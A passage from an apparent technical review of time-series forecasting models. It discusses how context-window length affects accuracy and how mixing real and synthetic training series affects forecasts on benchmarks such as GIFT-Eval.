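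A short window hurts accuracy more on high-frequency data. Meyer and colleagues limited t0-alpha to the last 64 observations on 12 benchmark tasks. Compared with its full window of up to 8,192, the error rose by 42% on hourly series but by only 3.7% on daily and slower ones. Sixty-four hours cover less than three daily cycles, while 64 days cover nine weekly ones. A short history is therefore less of a handicap for monthly sales than the hourly experiments might suggest, and the M4 results with 24 months of history support this.

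### Do dissimilar training series help or hurt?

Comparing released models cannot answer this question, because they differ in data, design and training all at once. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, instead kept the network and the amount of training fixed and changed only the corpus. They had three types of data:

- 4.5 million real series from many fields
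- 10 million synthetic series, generated from random combinations of mainly periodic patterns
- weighted averages of randomly chosen real series

Training on the synthetic series alone gave the worst forecasts on GIFT-Eval. Training on real series alone did better, and combining the two did considerably better still. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so the synthetic series in the combined corpus replaced some of the real data. This replacement improved forecasts of real series, which is strong evidence that training series can be useful without looking like the target. Enriching the data also helped more than enlarging the network.

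The results from the best version of their model are harder to interpret because its training set included data related to 23 of the 97 test cases. That set also had 10 million weighted averages instead of 4 million, so the version's advantage could come from greater variety or from leakage. The version without this overlap was still statistically indistinguishable from Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

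*Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) treats how closely synthetic series resemble real ones and how useful they are for training as separate properties. For both network designs it tested, the best training corpora combined real and synthetic series. This fits the view that a model needs to have seen a wide range of possible processes. An unrealistic series can help if it contains a pattern that real series sometimes share.

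Synthetic data now make up a large part of training. In the last phase of t0-alpha's training, 66% of the series drawn came from synthetic generators, 26% were mixtures of real series, and only 8% were unaltered real series. Meyer and colleagues left out two very large collections of climate data because the series were too similar to each other, so they were evidently more concerned about having too much of one kind of series than about having too many kinds.

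All of these experiments used flexible networks, most of them with long windows, so they do not contradict the finding that dissimilar series harm a pooled linear regression. They also measure average error over many tasks, and a corpus that lowers the average on GIFT-Eval could still make forecasts worse for one field. Testing this would require adding real series from unrelated fields one group at a time, keeping the number of target-like series fixed, and measuring the error separately for each kind of target. The experiments by Butera and colleagues on simulated domains come closest to this, and their result depended on the length of the window.
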